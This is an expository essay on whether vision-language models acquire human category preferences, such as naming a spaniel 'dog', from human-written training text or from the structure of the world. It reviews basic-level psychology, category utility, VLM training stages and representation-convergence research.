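# Do vision-language models inherit human categories from their training text, and what would show it?

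## Human categories and how a vision-language model is trained

People can correctly call a cocker spaniel in a photograph an animal, a dog or a cocker spaniel, but most choose "dog" when they have to pick one name. Vision-language models (VLMs), AI systems that take images and text as input and answer in text, often choose "dog" too, although no engineer writes a rule that makes them prefer it.

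Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested two openly available models and concluded that VLMs acquire human habits of categorization from the human data in their training sets. This is plausible because people wrote much of what such a model learns from, but a model might come to prefer "dog" for some other reason, and a match between its answers and people's answers does not show which explanation is right. Distinguishing between them requires a fairly exact account of how people categorize and of where in training human choices about categories can enter a model.

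### The basic level

Psychologists treat the spaniel's three names as levels of a hierarchy, following the classic paper *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976). "Dog" belongs to the basic level, the middle level that people use most readily. "Animal" belongs to the superordinate level above it, and "spaniel" to the subordinate level below it. A hypernym is a word for a category that contains another, so "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" of "spaniel". Rosch and colleagues attributed the basic level to the way attributes cluster in the world (animals with feathers tend to have wings), but their evidence that the level exists does not depend on that explanation.

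In the simplest of their twelve experiments, students wrote names under color pictures of objects such as guitars, trucks and socks. Of the 1,618 names they wrote, 1,595 were at the basic level. Some students wrote "guitar" even when their packets showed two kinds of guitar and the word didn't distinguish between them. In a follow-up test, students from the same pool knew nearly all the other names, except those of some trees and fish. People also didn't simply choose the most common word, since the superordinate word was more common in written English in nine of the fifteen cases where the researchers could compare frequencies.

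People might call a picture "dog" only out of habit, so another of the experiments measured speed. Forty-five students each heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to confirm or reject the name. They took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. Subordinate names were slowest even though the false names always came from a remote category, such as "apple" for a chair, so students could reject a false subordinate name without attending to fine detail. Subordinate names also tend to be longer ("cross-cutting hand saw"), which might account for some of the delay. However, Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, cite later experiments with invented categories in which the basic level kept its advantage after the experimenters controlled for such differences between the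 words.

Another experiment used priming, in which a cue comes shortly before the thing to be perceived. Students saw a card with an object on one side and an abstract design on the other, flashed for a fifth of a second behind a patterned mask, and had to say which side the object was on. With no cue they were right 81% of the time. Hearing the basic-level name beforehand raised this to 90%, and hearing the subordinate name raised it to 88%. Students who heard the superordinate name scored 69%, which was not significantly different from the score without a cue. Apparently the word "chair", unlike "furniture", calls up something enough like a chair to help a person spot one.

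Rosch and colleagues also compared the shapes of objects. They traced outlines from photographs, adjusted them to the same size and computed how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, an object overlapped more with members of its own basic category than with other members of the superordinate category. When they averaged two outlines from the same basic category into one drawing, students named 25 of the 32 drawings correctly. When they averaged outlines from different basic categories within a superordinate category, such as a chair and a bed, students could not place the drawing in that superordinate category better than chance unless one of the two objects was still recognizable.

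Students wrote down the movements they make when they use an object. They agreed on only two movements for tools in general, but on about 19 for a hammer, a saw or a screwdriver. Naming the exact kind of hammer added no more movements.

Finally, three-year-olds looked at three pictures and pointed to the two that were "the same kind of thing". Given two cats and a car, they were right 99% of the time. When the matching pair shared only a superordinate category, as a car and a motorcycle do, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Each condition had only ten children. Two cats also look alike and share a name, so the result does not show which similarity the children used. They probably did not rely on the name alone, because they could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs that they sorted almost perfectly.

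The main figures from Rosch and colleagues, side by side:

| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names written freely (8 more fitted no level) | 1 | 1,595 | 14 |
| Time to confirm a name, in milliseconds | 591 | 535 | 659 |
| Correct detection of a masked object after its name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Attributes in common (furniture) | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Movements in common (tools) | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
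| Correct sorting by three-year-olds | 55% | 99% | not tested |

The measures agree less closely than a single word like "basic" suggests. In naming and speed, the basic level has an advantage over both the superordinate and subordinate levels. In detection, attributes and movements, there is a large gain from the superordinate to the basic level, then little or none at the subordinate level. The finding is strong because both patterns single out the same level, in tasks as different as pointing at pictures and describing how to sit down. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, add that measures from linguistics and anthropology also identify this level, and that people's lists of attributes for it include many parts, such as legs and handles.

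The basic level is not fixed by biology, though. It varies between peoples, so "the human basic level" always means the basic level of a particular people. Rosch and colleagues had expected "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic, following anthropologists' work on how peoples classify plants and animals, but their Californian students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic. Lupyan (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Categorization*, attributes this to knowledge. Typical Americans know more about mammals than about birds and plants, so "dog" and "bird" are both basic for them, although a zoologist would rank the two groups very differently. Tanaka and Taylor mention fieldwork among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who commonly identify a tree as an oak rather than as a tree.

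### Typicality

People see some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin rather than a penguin for birds. Psychologists call this typicality. Lupyan reports that people confirm membership faster for typical items and generalize from them more freely. People told that robins have a high concentration of potassium in their blood are fairly ready to believe that all birds do, but they are less ready to believe it if told the same about penguins.

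Researchers usually measure typicality by asking people to rate it. In *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, Uyeda and Mandler (1980) had 50 students rate each category's members from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). They suggested that the students imagine teaching a child what a dog is, and consider whether they would point to a German shepherd or a Pekingese. Among the birds, dove had the best average rating at 2.04, followed by robin at 2.16. Chicken scored 4.32 and vulture 4.74. The ratings for clothing correlated at 0.94 with those from an earlier study by Eleanor Rosch, but the ratings for birds correlated at only 0.71. Human ratings can therefore differ between studies, so a model that doesn't reproduce one list of bird ratings exactly may still rate birds as people do.

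Why robins? Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typical members are those that share the most with the rest of their category. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 items, 20 from each of six categories such as fruit and vehicles. Each attribute then received a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and an item's score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

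family resemblance of x = Σ n(a), summed over every attribute a that x has,

where n(a) is the number of category members with attribute a. These scores correlated strongly with people's typicality ratings. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, so it was not the case that typical items met a definition and atypical ones fell short of it. On this account a robin is typical because it is small, flies and sings, as many other birds do, and a penguin lacks much of that.

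Typicality also matters: people tend to identify very atypical members of a category by their subordinate name first. Tanaka and Taylor describe an experiment by Gregory Murphy and Hiram Brownell in which people confirmed that a picture showed a penguin faster than that it showed a bird. A model that answers "dog" for a spaniel and "penguin" for a penguin therefore follows the human pattern in both cases, even though a scoring rule that required "bird" would mark "penguin" wrong.

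### The expert shift

One participant in the 1976 experiments had worked as an airplane mechanic. Most students wrote little about airplanes and pictured them from the top or the side. The mechanic listed many attributes that distinguish types of plane, and pictured the undersides and engines. Rosch and colleagues took this as a hint that knowledge can alter the preferred level, but the evidence came from only one person.

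Tanaka and Taylor tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts from local clubs, all with at least ten years' experience. They showed the experts pictures of common objects, about one every two seconds, and asked them to name each as quickly as they could. The pictures showed four dogs (a cocker spaniel, a beagle, a German shepherd and a Doberman), four birds and 78 other things. Each group was expert in only one of the two domains, so it served as a comparison for the other group.

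The experts used subordinate names on 57% of trials in their own domain and 21% outside it. Nobody used a superordinate name. Bird experts named the species 74% of the time, while dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time and otherwise called the animal a "dog", as most people would. Tanaka and Taylor's explanation is that birdwatching is mostly fast identification, whereas dog experts handle, train and breed one or two breeds. Only one of their experts had direct experience with the breeds in the pictures. Practice at telling kinds apart, rather than knowledge in general, seems to change the names people use.

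A speed test gave similar results. Bird experts confirmed a species name such as "robin" almost as quickly as they confirmed "bird" (635 versus 616 milliseconds). With dogs, where they were novices, they took longer to confirm a breed name than "dog" (731 versus 638 milliseconds).

Tanaka and Taylor argued that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach but leaves the basic level where it was. Dogs have roughly the same overall shape whoever is looking at them, and experts were about as fast at the basic level as at the subordinate one. Sawyer and colleagues, by contrast, speak of an "expert-shifted" basic level, which suggests that the level itself moves down. The more cautious use of "expert shift" is for the behavior alone, meaning that people who know a domain well use subordinate names more often.

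### How developers build and train a VLM

A common type of VLM has three parts. The image encoder, a neural network, turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The language backbone is a language model that already works on text alone. The projector, a much smaller network between them, converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the backbone uses for words. In LLaVA, an open research model from 2023, the encoder cuts a picture into 256 square patches and produces a vector for each. The projector converts these one by one, and the backbone receives the results as if they were 256 extra words in front of the user's question. The backbone then generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

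The parts have separate histories, and human categories can enter at several points.

The first stage is text pretraining, in which developers train the backbone to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. This stage uses no images. Some of the text states category relations explicitly, as in "a spaniel is a breed of dog" or "birds such as robins". Much more of the category information lies in which word writers use when several would do. A person who writes "I walked the dog" has made the same choice as the students in the naming experiment, and the training text contains vast numbers of such choices.

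The image encoder has its own earlier training, and here designs differ in a way that matters a good deal for the question of inheritance. Many VLMs, LLaVA included, use an encoder from CLIP, a system that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that learn together. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and pushes each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of the others. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, training lowers the quantity

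−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

for every image, and does the same in the other direction for every caption. The number τ sets how heavily the closest rivals count. Now suppose that most captions use the plain word "dog" for spaniels and terriers alike. Training will then pull the two kinds of picture toward nearly the same place. Captions that name the breed will pull them apart. So a CLIP encoder is not a neutral eye. The way people label things has influenced which images it places close together, before any language model is attached.

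Other encoders learn without text. The best known is probably DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on images without captions or labels. Its training runs two copies of a network on different crops of the same photograph and adjusts one copy to make its output match the other's. It also hides parts of the image and trains the network to predict their representations. If such an encoder places spaniels near terriers and far from cars, it did not learn that grouping from text.

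Human categories still had some influence on DINOv2 through the choice of its training pictures, although the network was given no text. People decided what to photograph. Meta's researchers also assembled the 142 million training images partly by searching the web for pictures that resembled those in existing research collections. One of these collections was ImageNet, whose makers had gathered its pictures by searching for nouns from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English.

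The next stage joins the parts by training the VLM to predict captions from images. In LLaVA, this stage used about 595,000 image-caption pairs and changed only the projector, leaving the encoder and backbone frozen. Other developers use far more data and adjust more of the model. In either case, the caption is the target, so training penalizes the model for producing "cocker spaniel" where the caption has "dog". A VLM with a DINOv2 encoder also goes through this stage, so it learns from text even though its encoder was trained without any. Many recent caption sets come from other models, and a VLM trained on them learns human naming habits indirectly.

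Post-training, the last stage, turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good answers, and often on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. LLaVA's instruction data came from GPT-4, which wrote questions and answers about pictures from human-written captions and object labels, without access to the pictures. The labels came from COCO, an image collection whose 80 object types include "dog" and "bird" but no dog breeds or bird species. These materials strongly favored basic-level names. Post-training is also the stage at which developers can most easily change that preference. If the encoder distinguishes the breeds, developers could get the model to name them by rewarding breed names, without changing the encoder.

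Newer models change parts of this process. Llama 3.2 Vision, one of the two models that Sawyer and colleagues tested, feeds image vectors into the backbone through additional layers rather than as extra words, and some developers train on images and text together from early on. Joint training makes the stages harder to separate, but human categories can still enter at all the same points. A finished VLM mixes the effects of text, captions, photographs and instructions, so an answer of "dog" could have come about in at least three ways.

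On the inheritance view, models have human-like categories because they learned them from text and captions that people wrote. On the convergence view, models and people have similar categories because both learn from the same structured world, and the categories would be similar even if the models had learned from no human text. The word-use view is only that models reproduce how people use category words, which they could do without having human-like categories.

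## The view that models take their categories from human text

People get many of their categories from language. Lupyan gives "twenty", "marsupial" and "unicorn" as examples, and few people would arrive at these just by looking around. Something similar may happen before children can speak. *The nature of label-induced categories*, a study of infants, concludes that labels can pass on the category boundaries of a child's community. On the inheritance view, models likewise get their categories from the human text they are trained on.

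Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) make the most general case for this view in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* They regard a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that many people worked out together, and that a learner can pick up far more easily than reinvent. Number words are their main example, because people without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that counts. They argue that a network that becomes good enough at predicting the next word also learns the structure behind the words, which they call "the world through human eyes". Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) describe the same transfer as encoding and decoding in *Generative Emergent Communication*. In their account, people form internal models of the world by seeing and acting, and collectively encode these models in language. A language model then decodes the language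 into something with a similar structure.

These are general arguments, and they leave open why a model would prefer "dog" to "spaniel". That needs a more specific account.

### From speakers to a model's answer

The proposed route starts with speakers, who mostly call a spaniel a dog. They do the same when they write captions and other text. Suppose that 85 of 100 captions for pictures of spaniels use "dog", 10 use "spaniel" and 5 use "animal". If q(w) is the share of captions that use the word w, and p(w) is the probability that the model gives to w, training lowers the quantity

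−Σ q(w) log p(w), summed over the words w.

This is smallest when p(w) = q(w) for every word, so a model that fits these captions perfectly gives "dog" a probability of 85%. If developers have the model output its most probable word, as they often do, it will answer "dog" every time, even though only 85% of the captions use that word.

In the last step, the model names a picture it has never seen. The image encoder gives a new picture of a spaniel a vector close to those of the spaniels in the training images, so the backbone assigns similar probabilities to the names. Even on the inheritance view, then, visual similarity determines which new pictures get the names that captions supply.

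A VLM can also apply a name to images after learning that name only through its language-model backbone. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs could identify birds in images at above-chance rates even though the word "bird" never accompanied an image in their training. Post-training may add to the influence of human categories. Sawyer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who compare a model's answers may favor basic-level names, perhaps without noticing.

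Sawyer and colleagues inferred from the match between models and people that VLMs get "cognitive categorization behaviors from the human data" used in training. Learning categories from human text would explain the match, but they tested finished models and did not vary the training data, so they did not test whether the text caused it.

### The preference in captions

Models can take a preference for certain categories from human text only if the text contains that preference. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, looked for it in captions by speakers of 31 languages for a collection of 3,600 photographs. They left out five other languages in the collection because they did not trust machine translation for them. They translated the captions into English and matched the nouns to 649 WordNet categories, under 25 broad headings such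 as animal, furniture and vehicle. They also marked by hand which of the 25 kinds of thing each photograph showed, so that they could discard mentions of absent objects, such as the camera in "a woman standing with her back to the camera". On a sample of 155 captions, the method found 240 of the 247 mentions that a human annotator found, and made seven false matches.

Berger and Ponti then measured how deep each mention was in the WordNet hierarchy. In every language, most mentions were at levels 5 to 10. They take this as support for the basic level that Rosch and colleagues described.

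This result is weaker support than it sounds. WordNet has many intermediate categories that nobody uses in conversation, and "squirrel" is six steps below "animal", so a band of six levels can include names that psychologists would assign to different levels. Most WordNet nouns are also at middle depths, so writers who picked nouns at random would mostly use nouns from those depths too. Berger and Ponti do not compare their result with such a baseline. They had only two annotators per language, and translation may have replaced some specific words with more general English ones.

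The annotators also had instructions to name objects "as specifically as practical", with "young boy" preferred to "person". This probably reduced the number of very general names, but the annotators still seldom used the most specific ones. For the inheritance view, it hardly matters whether a preference was spontaneous or came from a guideline, since a model trains on the captions either way. Instructions to annotators may be one way human categories get into models.

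People also describe the same photographs differently in different languages. Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese captions for about 120,000 photographs from COCO, with about five captions per photograph in each language. Clothing was mentioned about twice as often in the Japanese captions, and furniture 1.4 times as often in the English ones. These figures measure what people choose to mention, not how specifically they name it, but they show that the content of captions depends on more than the images.

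Other properties of words also help predict which concepts are basic. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith? (2019)* describes a program that predicts whether people would label a WordNet concept as basic, using features of the word, its frequency and its place in the hierarchy. The program was accurate within a single domain and slightly less so across domains. Because it used the hierarchy, its accuracy does not show that text alone would be enough.

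### How text reveals a hierarchy

Besides preferring the word "dog", people know that dogs are animals. A model could learn this from text in at least two ways.

Some sentences nearly state that one thing is a kind of another. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, gives the example of an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang". Readers who have never heard of a Bambara ndang, and have only a vague idea of a bow lute, can still tell that the first is a kind of the second. "Birds such as crows", "crows and other birds" and "birds, including crows" similarly indicate that crows are birds. Hearst searched 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia and found 7,067 sentences containing "such as". Only 152 relations met the strict condition that both nouns have few or no modifiers. These included penguins and albatrosses as seabirds,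 but also a few mistakes, such as a king as an institution.

Explicit patterns are rare in a small collection of text, but a large collection contains many of them. In *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, Nickel, Kiela and Roller (2018) extracted about 431,000 distinct word pairs from news text and Wikipedia, keeping only pairs that appeared in at least two kinds of pattern. Simple methods based on these pairs consistently detected hypernyms better than methods that compared the contexts in which words appear.

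Models could also learn categories from the contexts in which words appear. A hypernym, or broader term, should fit wherever a narrower word fits, and in other contexts too. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications (2023)* illustrates this with a small set of sentences in which a dog, a mammal and an animal all bark; a bat, a mammal and an animal all fly; and only an animal grows. The contexts of "dog" are a subset of those of "mammal", which are a subset of those of "animal", so a learner could recover the hierarchy without any sentence that states it.

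Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, tested the idea on real text. They took the most characteristic contexts of each noun and checked whether all of them also occurred with another noun, searching the web when their 18 million words of news were too few. Their sample had 113 cases in which one word implied another, mostly because the first was narrower in meaning or the two were synonyms. In 97 of these (86%), all the characteristic contexts of the first word also occurred with the second, as expected. Nearly all the exceptions involved words with more than one meaning. For example, "capital" can mean a town or money, and "town" doesn't appear in sentences about money. Shared contexts were a less reliable sign of implication. All of one word's characteristic contexts occurred with the other in 139 cases, but only 97 of these (70%)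 were real implications.

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) point out a further difficulty in *Hypernyms under Siege*. People rarely write "the vertebrate barks", even when it is true, because a more specific word suits the sentence better. Shwartz and colleagues also compared many measures and found that none worked best in every case. This is a problem for the theory of nested contexts but not for the inheritance view as a whole. People leave out such sentences partly because they prefer certain names, and a model that predicts text well will learn that preference too.

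Recent work suggests that a model may not need either kind of evidence in such a clear form. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. They found that this association falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet:

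f(d) = α e^(−βd),

where d is the number of steps between the words. In their example, a small hierarchy of plants and animals, the fitted value of β was 1.235, so the association shrinks by about 70% with each step. They then proved that, in a regular hierarchy, any association that is positive and weakens with distance gives word vectors a particular structure. Apart from variation with depth, the largest differences among the vectors separate the broadest branches, and smaller differences separate finer ones. In the example, plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec, a simple method for turning words into vectors, and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.

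A hierarchy can form in a language model from counts of which words appear together alone. But this hierarchy runs from coarse to fine without singling out a middle level. If a model prefers "dog" to both "animal" and "spaniel", the preference must come from something else, and the most obvious source in text is how often people use each name. The counts also don't show where the hierarchy came from. Writers may mention different birds together because their language has the word "bird", or because birds are alike and live in the same places.

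### A claim that can fail

A test of inheritance therefore has to change the human contribution and leave the world alone. A model has inherited a regularity from text if changing how people categorize in the text, with the images and architecture held fixed, would change that regularity in the model. If R(T, I, A) is the regularity in a model trained on text T and images I with architecture A, the claim is that

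R(T′, I, A) ≠ R(T, I, A),

where T′ is the same text except for how its writers categorize. "Text" here includes captions. The difference also has to be larger than the one between two training runs on identical data, and it should follow the direction of the change.

Suppose researchers rewrote every caption and document in a model's training data to usually name dogs by breed and only occasionally use "dog". If a model trained on the new text answered "spaniel", the original model's preference for "dog" was inherited from its text. If the new model still favored "dog", the inheritance claim would be false for that preference. A partial shift toward breed names would mean that the preference was partly inherited.

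The change must affect how the model categorizes things, not just the words it uses. If researchers replaced "dog" with an invented word everywhere, the model would use the invented word, but this would only show that models learn vocabulary from text. The definition also excludes human influence through the choice of photographs, since the images stay the same. A preference could begin in the structure of the world, pass into human speech and reach the model through text, and it would still count as inherited if changing the text changed it.

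The claim has three versions of differing strength, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The weakest is that models inherit names, the words they produce for pictures. Training on captions rewards models for using the words people use, so this version is very likely at least partly true.

A stronger claim is that models inherit groupings, or which things they treat as alike when nobody asks for a name. Lupyan describes a study in which speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese divided containers differently among words like "box" and "jar", but these differences did not predict how they sorted the same containers by similarity. In other cases, names do influence groupings. When two-and-a-half-year-olds hear that a typical bird lives in a nest, they often judge that a stegosaurus of similar appearance does too, and that a dodo doesn't. If the experimenter calls the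 animals by their category names, the children are more likely to go by category than by looks. Captions might affect an image encoder in a similar way, but a test would have to measure how the model sorts images or how close their vectors are, because its choice of words could change while its groupings stayed the same.

The strongest claim is that models inherit human ways of processing and so arrive at categories much as people do. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that a model trained on human text may learn "the same underlying neurological or psychological behaviors". The argument of Lupyan and colleagues gives this claim some support, since good prediction may require a model to recover part of what produced the text. But text mostly contains the results of categorization. A caption that reads "dog" doesn't show that people need about a tenth of a second longer to confirm "spaniel". Many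 different processes could produce the same names, and training on captions does not favor the human one. To support the claim, researchers would have to change the text and find a corresponding change in how the model reaches its answers, for example in which cues help it recognize a partly hidden object.

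## The view that similar categories come from a shared world

Besides text, models and people both learn from a world in which dogs look much more like other dogs than like cats. According to the convergence view, this shared world is enough to give them similar categories.

### Features come in bundles

Rosch and colleagues made the classic version of this argument in 1976, against a view then common in psychology and anthropology. They cited the anthropologist Edmund Leach, who held that a young child perceives a continuum and learns from others to divide it into separate, named things. They replied that this would be reasonable only if every combination of attributes were equally likely. Feathers would then occur with fur as often as with wings, and things that look like cats would be as good to sit on as things that look like chairs. In reality, many combinations are rare or never occur,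 and Rosch and colleagues argued that people draw category boundaries where these combinations are missing or rare.

Gaps alone don't explain why people prefer the middle level, since there is also a gap between animals and vehicles, and a smaller one between spaniels and terriers. Rosch and colleagues attributed the preference to two opposing pressures. People can predict more about a thing when they put it in a narrow category, such as spaniel rather than animal. But wide categories take less effort to use, because they let people ignore differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand. On this account, the basic level is the widest level at which the members of a category still share many attributes.

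### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues expressed this idea in terms of cue validity, the probability P(c|f) that a thing belongs to category c given that it has feature f. Wings have high cue validity for birds because most things with wings are birds. They proposed scoring a whole category by adding up the cue validities of its features. They expected furniture to score low because its members share few features, and kitchen chairs to score low because they share most of their features with other chairs.

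The objection is that cue validity always favors the widest category. Every bird is an animal, so the probability that a winged thing is an animal can't be lower than the probability that it is a bird. The same holds for any feature and any pair of nested categories. Rosch and colleagues anticipated this in a footnote, answering that their score is not a true probability because it depends on the attributes common to a category's members and ignores the category's size. This avoids the problem but requires a rule for how common an attribute must be to count, and Rosch and Mervis had found that hardly any attribute applies to every member of a category.

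Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure that needs no such rule. The category utility of c is

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²], summed over all features f.

Here P(c) is the share of all items that belong to the category, P(f) is the share of all items that have the feature, and P(f|c) is the share of the category's members that have it. The squares represent correct guesses. If 30% of items have a feature, and a person attributes it to a random 30% of items, the person will correctly attribute it to 0.3² = 9% of all items. The bracket is therefore how much knowing the category improves such guesses. The sum tends to be larger for narrow categories, because their members are more alike, but their P(c) is smaller, so they improve guesses about fewer items.

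A toy world shows how the two factors trade off. It has eight equally common items in two superordinate categories of four, and each of these divides into two basic categories of two. Each superordinate category has one feature that all its members have and nothing else has. Each basic category has three such features, and each item has one. Without any knowledge of categories, the sum of the squares is

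Σ P(f)² = 2 × (1/2)² + 12 × (1/4)² + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.375.

All members of a superordinate category share one feature. Six other features each appear in half of the members, and four more each appear in a quarter. The other two rows come from the same kind of count.

| Level | Sum of squares within the category | Category utility |
|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 1 + 6 × (1/2)² + 4 × (1/4)² = 2.75 | 1/2 × (2.75 − 1.375) = 0.69 |
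| Basic | 4 + 2 × (1/2)² = 4.5 | 1/4 × (4.5 − 1.375) = 0.78 |
| Single item | 5 | 1/8 × (5 − 1.375) = 0.45 |

The middle level has the highest utility, although this world contains no language. Summing cue validity over every feature found in a category gives 11, 5.5 and 2.75 from top to bottom, so the widest category scores highest, consistent with the objection. If only features shared by all members count, the totals are 1, 3.5 and 2.75. The middle level then scores highest, so the footnote's answer also works in this simple case.

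The result depends on the size of the bundles. If each basic category had one feature of its own instead of three, the superordinate level would score highest, with 0.44 against 0.41 for the next level. Extra features of single items matter much less. With the original bundles, the item level would score highest only if each item had more than 22 features of its own. By this measure, an expert could learn a great deal about each kind of dog without changing which level is basic, which is close to what Tanaka and Taylor argued.

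Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining basic categories*, report that category utility predicted the basic level in both natural and artificial hierarchies. They regard the linguistic and developmental facts about basic categories as effects of the categories' usefulness, not causes. The artificial hierarchies are stronger evidence, since people have no history of naming invented things. Corter, Gluck and Bower, in *Basic Levels in Hierarchically Structured Categories*, used fictitious diseases to test whether features alone could produce a basic level. Researchers still disagree about the formula for predicting the basic level. *Debunking the Basic Level* introduces a rival measure, which assumes that a rational categorizer's attention occasionally slips, and compares it with category utility on data from eight classical experiments.

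None of these measures determines which features to count. Rosch and colleagues took their attribute lists from words that English-speaking students wrote down, although their shape comparisons did not depend on word lists. Rosch later cautioned that the principles concern how categories form in a culture, not how children develop them or how adults process them. If the world's structure shaped the categories of English and reached models only through English text, the models would still have inherited those categories from the text. The convergence view requires the world's structure to act on the model directly.

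### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks with different training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about the same dog are two partial records of one event, so a network that learns enough from either kind of record should arrive at a similar internal model. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

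Two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number, because each network has its own coordinates. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network places close together. For every item i, they listed its k nearest neighbors in network A and in network B, and measured the overlap:

alignment = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that both networks give every item the same neighbors, and two unrelated networks score about k/n, where n is the number of items. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers give pictures to the image model and the captions of those pictures to the language model.

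Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training goal and data. The models that did well on more visual tasks also agreed more with one another. The researchers then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the image models. In a smaller study, they arranged colors by how often they occur together, once in images and once in text. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colors look to people.

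They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealized world. Some networks learn to distinguish observations that occur together from observations that don't. In the ideal case, the similarity between the vectors of two observations a and b becomes

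log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

which is how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Nava and Wyart measured the same sort of association between words. If every event has exactly one image and one description, the probabilities are the same for images and text, so both networks learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly holds only in the one-to-one case. Their highest alignment between an image model and a language model was also only 0.16, and they left open whether the remainder was noise or real disagreement.

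Perfect alignment would explain why a model places spaniels near terriers, as people do, but not why it answers "dog" rather than "spaniel" or "animal", because a set of similarities doesn't favor any level of generality. To explain the choice of level, the convergence view also needs something like category utility.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence was a statistical artifact. Common measures give higher scores to networks with longer vectors, even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and counting only agreement above the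 level found in shuffled pairs. For a common measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbors, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart items are. Categories probably depend most on neighbors, so the corrected result still supports the convergence view.

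Image models and language models seem to agree more on broad similarities than on fine ones. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbor of a car may be only loosely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore increased the number of pictures to 15 million. The average overlap between the ten nearest neighbors in an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models still agreed strongly. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbor in the image model might be another car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. With larger neighborhoods, each containing 1% of the pictures, the agreement did not shrink as the collection grew.

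Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence against convergence on a single representation. It is weaker evidence against the claim about categories, since "dog" is a coarse grouping. They also compared models on ImageNet, averaging the vectors of all the pictures in each class. Similarities between classes correlated at 0.79 between the image and language models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. But ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so this comparison doesn't measure agreement at the basic level in particular.

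They also found that recent language models no longer become more aligned with vision as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, but 0.66 with careful descriptions by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model summarized these descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. With clean captions, the best pairs of separately trained image and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, so Huh and colleagues' score of 0.16 probably understated the agreement. The new overlap is higher than that between CLIP's image and text vectors, but well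 below the figure of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Some agreement between networks may come from their design rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar to one another than trained ones were, with average similarities of 0.864 and 0.612. But shared design is a less likely explanation when a language model's captions and an image model's pictures have the same neighbors.

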